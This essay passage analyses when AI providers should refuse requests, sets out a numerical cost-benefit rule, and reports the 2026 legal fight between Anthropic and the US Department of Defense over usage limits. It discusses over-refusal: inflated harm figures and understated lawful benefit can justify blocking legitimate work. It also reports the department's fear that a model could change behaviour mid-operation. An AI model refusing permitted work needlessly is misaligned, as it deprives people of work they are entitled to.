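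Some supporters of refusals reject the comparison between AI models and machines like video recorders. A recorder does the same thing whatever its owner intends, they argue, while a model produces a new answer to a particular person's request. They see the provider as offering something like a professional service, and professionals are expected to use judgment. American pharmacists, for example, share responsibility with the prescribing doctor for ensuring that a prescription for a controlled drug has a legitimate medical purpose, and they can face penalties for knowingly filling one that doesn't. Many locksmiths ask for proof that a customer lives in the house before they open the door.

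Pharmacists and locksmiths have information that an AI provider usually lacks. A pharmacist has a doctor's prescription and can telephone to check it. A locksmith can compare the address on a driving licence with the number on the house. A classifier may have only a few lines of text. Trusted access programmes supply some of the missing information, which is a reason to prefer them to blanket refusals. Pharmacists also need a licence, and a state board hears complaints about them. A provider that claims a professional's discretion but doesn't accept outside supervision avoids the accountability that comes with it.

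How well the comparison works depends on what the user wants. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. A model that explains how a type of lock or malware works is closer to the teacher, or to a library book, and librarians don't normally ask readers to justify their interest. An AI agent that logs in to a server and exploits a flaw is more like the locksmith opening the door, and asking for proof of permission seems quite ordinary in that case.

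This suggests that providers should usually check actions more strictly than explanations. The exceptions are a few subjects, such as making a pathogen more dangerous, where the explanation may be most of what an attacker needs.

### A rule for refusing

These arguments are partly about quantities, so it helps to write the quantities down. Let p be the chance that the requester is harmful, u the share of the harm that refusing would prevent, H the harm that such a person would do, and B the benefit that a lawful user loses. Refusing is worthwhile when

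p × u × H > (1 − p) × B

The left side is the harm a refusal is expected to prevent, and the right side is the lawful benefit it is expected to destroy. The table shows the rule applied to two invented cases.

| | Possible catastrophe | Petty misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the requester is harmful (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| Share of harm prevented (u) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Harm (H) | $10 billion | $10 |
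| Benefit lost by a lawful user (B) | $50 | $1 |
| Expected harm prevented | $10,000 | $0.15 |
| Expected benefit lost | About $50 | $0.70 |
| Decision | Refuse | Answer |
| Value of p at which the decision changes | About 1 in 20 million | About 67% |

The last row comes from solving the rule for p, which gives B / (B + uH). The provider should answer in the petty case even though almost a third of requesters mean harm, and refuse everyone in the other case even though 99,999 out of 100,000 requesters are innocent. Under similar guidance in Anthropic's constitution, Claude should decline some tasks even if only one requester in a million could use them to hurt people, and help with others even if most requesters have bad intentions.

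The rule also indicates roughly how effective vetting must be. With the catastrophic figures, vetting would have to make harmful requesters more than 200 times rarer to justify answering a user who gains only $50. If the answer is worth $5,000 to a professional scientist, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200,000, and vetting only has to halve the risk. Trusted access therefore makes most sense for people whose work is both honest and valuable.

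u falls towards zero if attackers can get an equivalent answer elsewhere. Providers know least about p, because nobody can measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 when most of the harmful people are never identified. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, the expected harm prevented in the catastrophic case would be $10, not $10,000, and the provider should answer. A very large H, such as $10 billion, also makes almost any refusal easy to justify, because p can then be tiny. A provider that relies on such figures ought to have some evidence that the disaster could happen and that its own answer would contribute to it.

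B is also easy to underestimate, because much of the benefit of lawful work goes to people other than the requester. Suppose that one lawful requester in 100,000 would use the answer to prevent a disaster of the same size, and that a refusal has a one in ten chance of stopping them. That adds about $10,000 to the benefit lost, which makes the two sides of the catastrophic case almost equal. Some people in vaccine research and software security do this kind of preventive work.

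Even with perfect numbers, the rule would add up money regardless of who loses it, so a small inconvenience for everyone could count as much as the same virologist losing a day's work every week. It would also let a provider estimate p from a user's nationality or religion if that improved the prediction, which most people would call discrimination. The rule doesn't specify who chooses the numbers either. At present the provider does, and it has its own interests on both sides of the inequality.

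### Lawful uses that Anthropic would not allow

The rule is based on harm rather than illegality, so a provider following it might refuse a lawful use. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic over whether one of the department's suppliers could refuse lawful uses.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the department's terms were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the department's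 prompts. The dispute was therefore about usage terms more than about a model declining requests. (One agency did run into ordinary refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.)

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never have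 a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months while the department changed suppliers. In March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government's lawyers later described a much narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department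 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told a court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This is the objection to private firms replacing courts, made by a government. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but none of them chose Amodei. The department also made a technical argument. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Press reports identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

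Anthropic answered that it left military decisions to the department, and that the department could buy from someone else if it disliked the terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The company also gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence in the California case.

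Two courts then reached opposite results under the two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had imposed the penalties without giving the company a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the law Hegseth had invoked, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

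On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might not be able to change a deployed model, but its training shapes every new version, and the department will need those versions. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" changes that would stop Claude from performing national security work. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the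 department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

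Henderson's concern also applies to other providers, since they train their models to refuse too. On the majority's reading, almost any refusal that hinders the department could support a finding of risk. The majority's best point is that a commander can't easily check what a new version of a model will do in an emergency. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable". But models from suppliers that accept every lawful use are equally unpredictable.

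On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A victory might come too late to win back the business, since Vincent reported in September that the department had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

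Neither court held that a provider must permit every lawful use, but they disagreed about how far the government may go beyond taking its business elsewhere. The decision rule doesn't help much with that question, because the requester was the government rather than an anonymous stranger who might be a criminal, and much of the feared harm was to privacy and to limits on state power, which are hard to value in dollars.

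The government also acted against Anthropic for opposite reasons. In February it punished the company for restricting Claude too much, and in June it cut off Fable 5 after a report that the model's safeguards could fail. EFF, which had compared language models with video recorders, supported Anthropic against the Department of War in a joint brief with the Cato Institute and others, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. EFF's positions are consistent if it objects to the state dictating what a general-purpose tool must do, whether the state wants to add a restriction or remove one.
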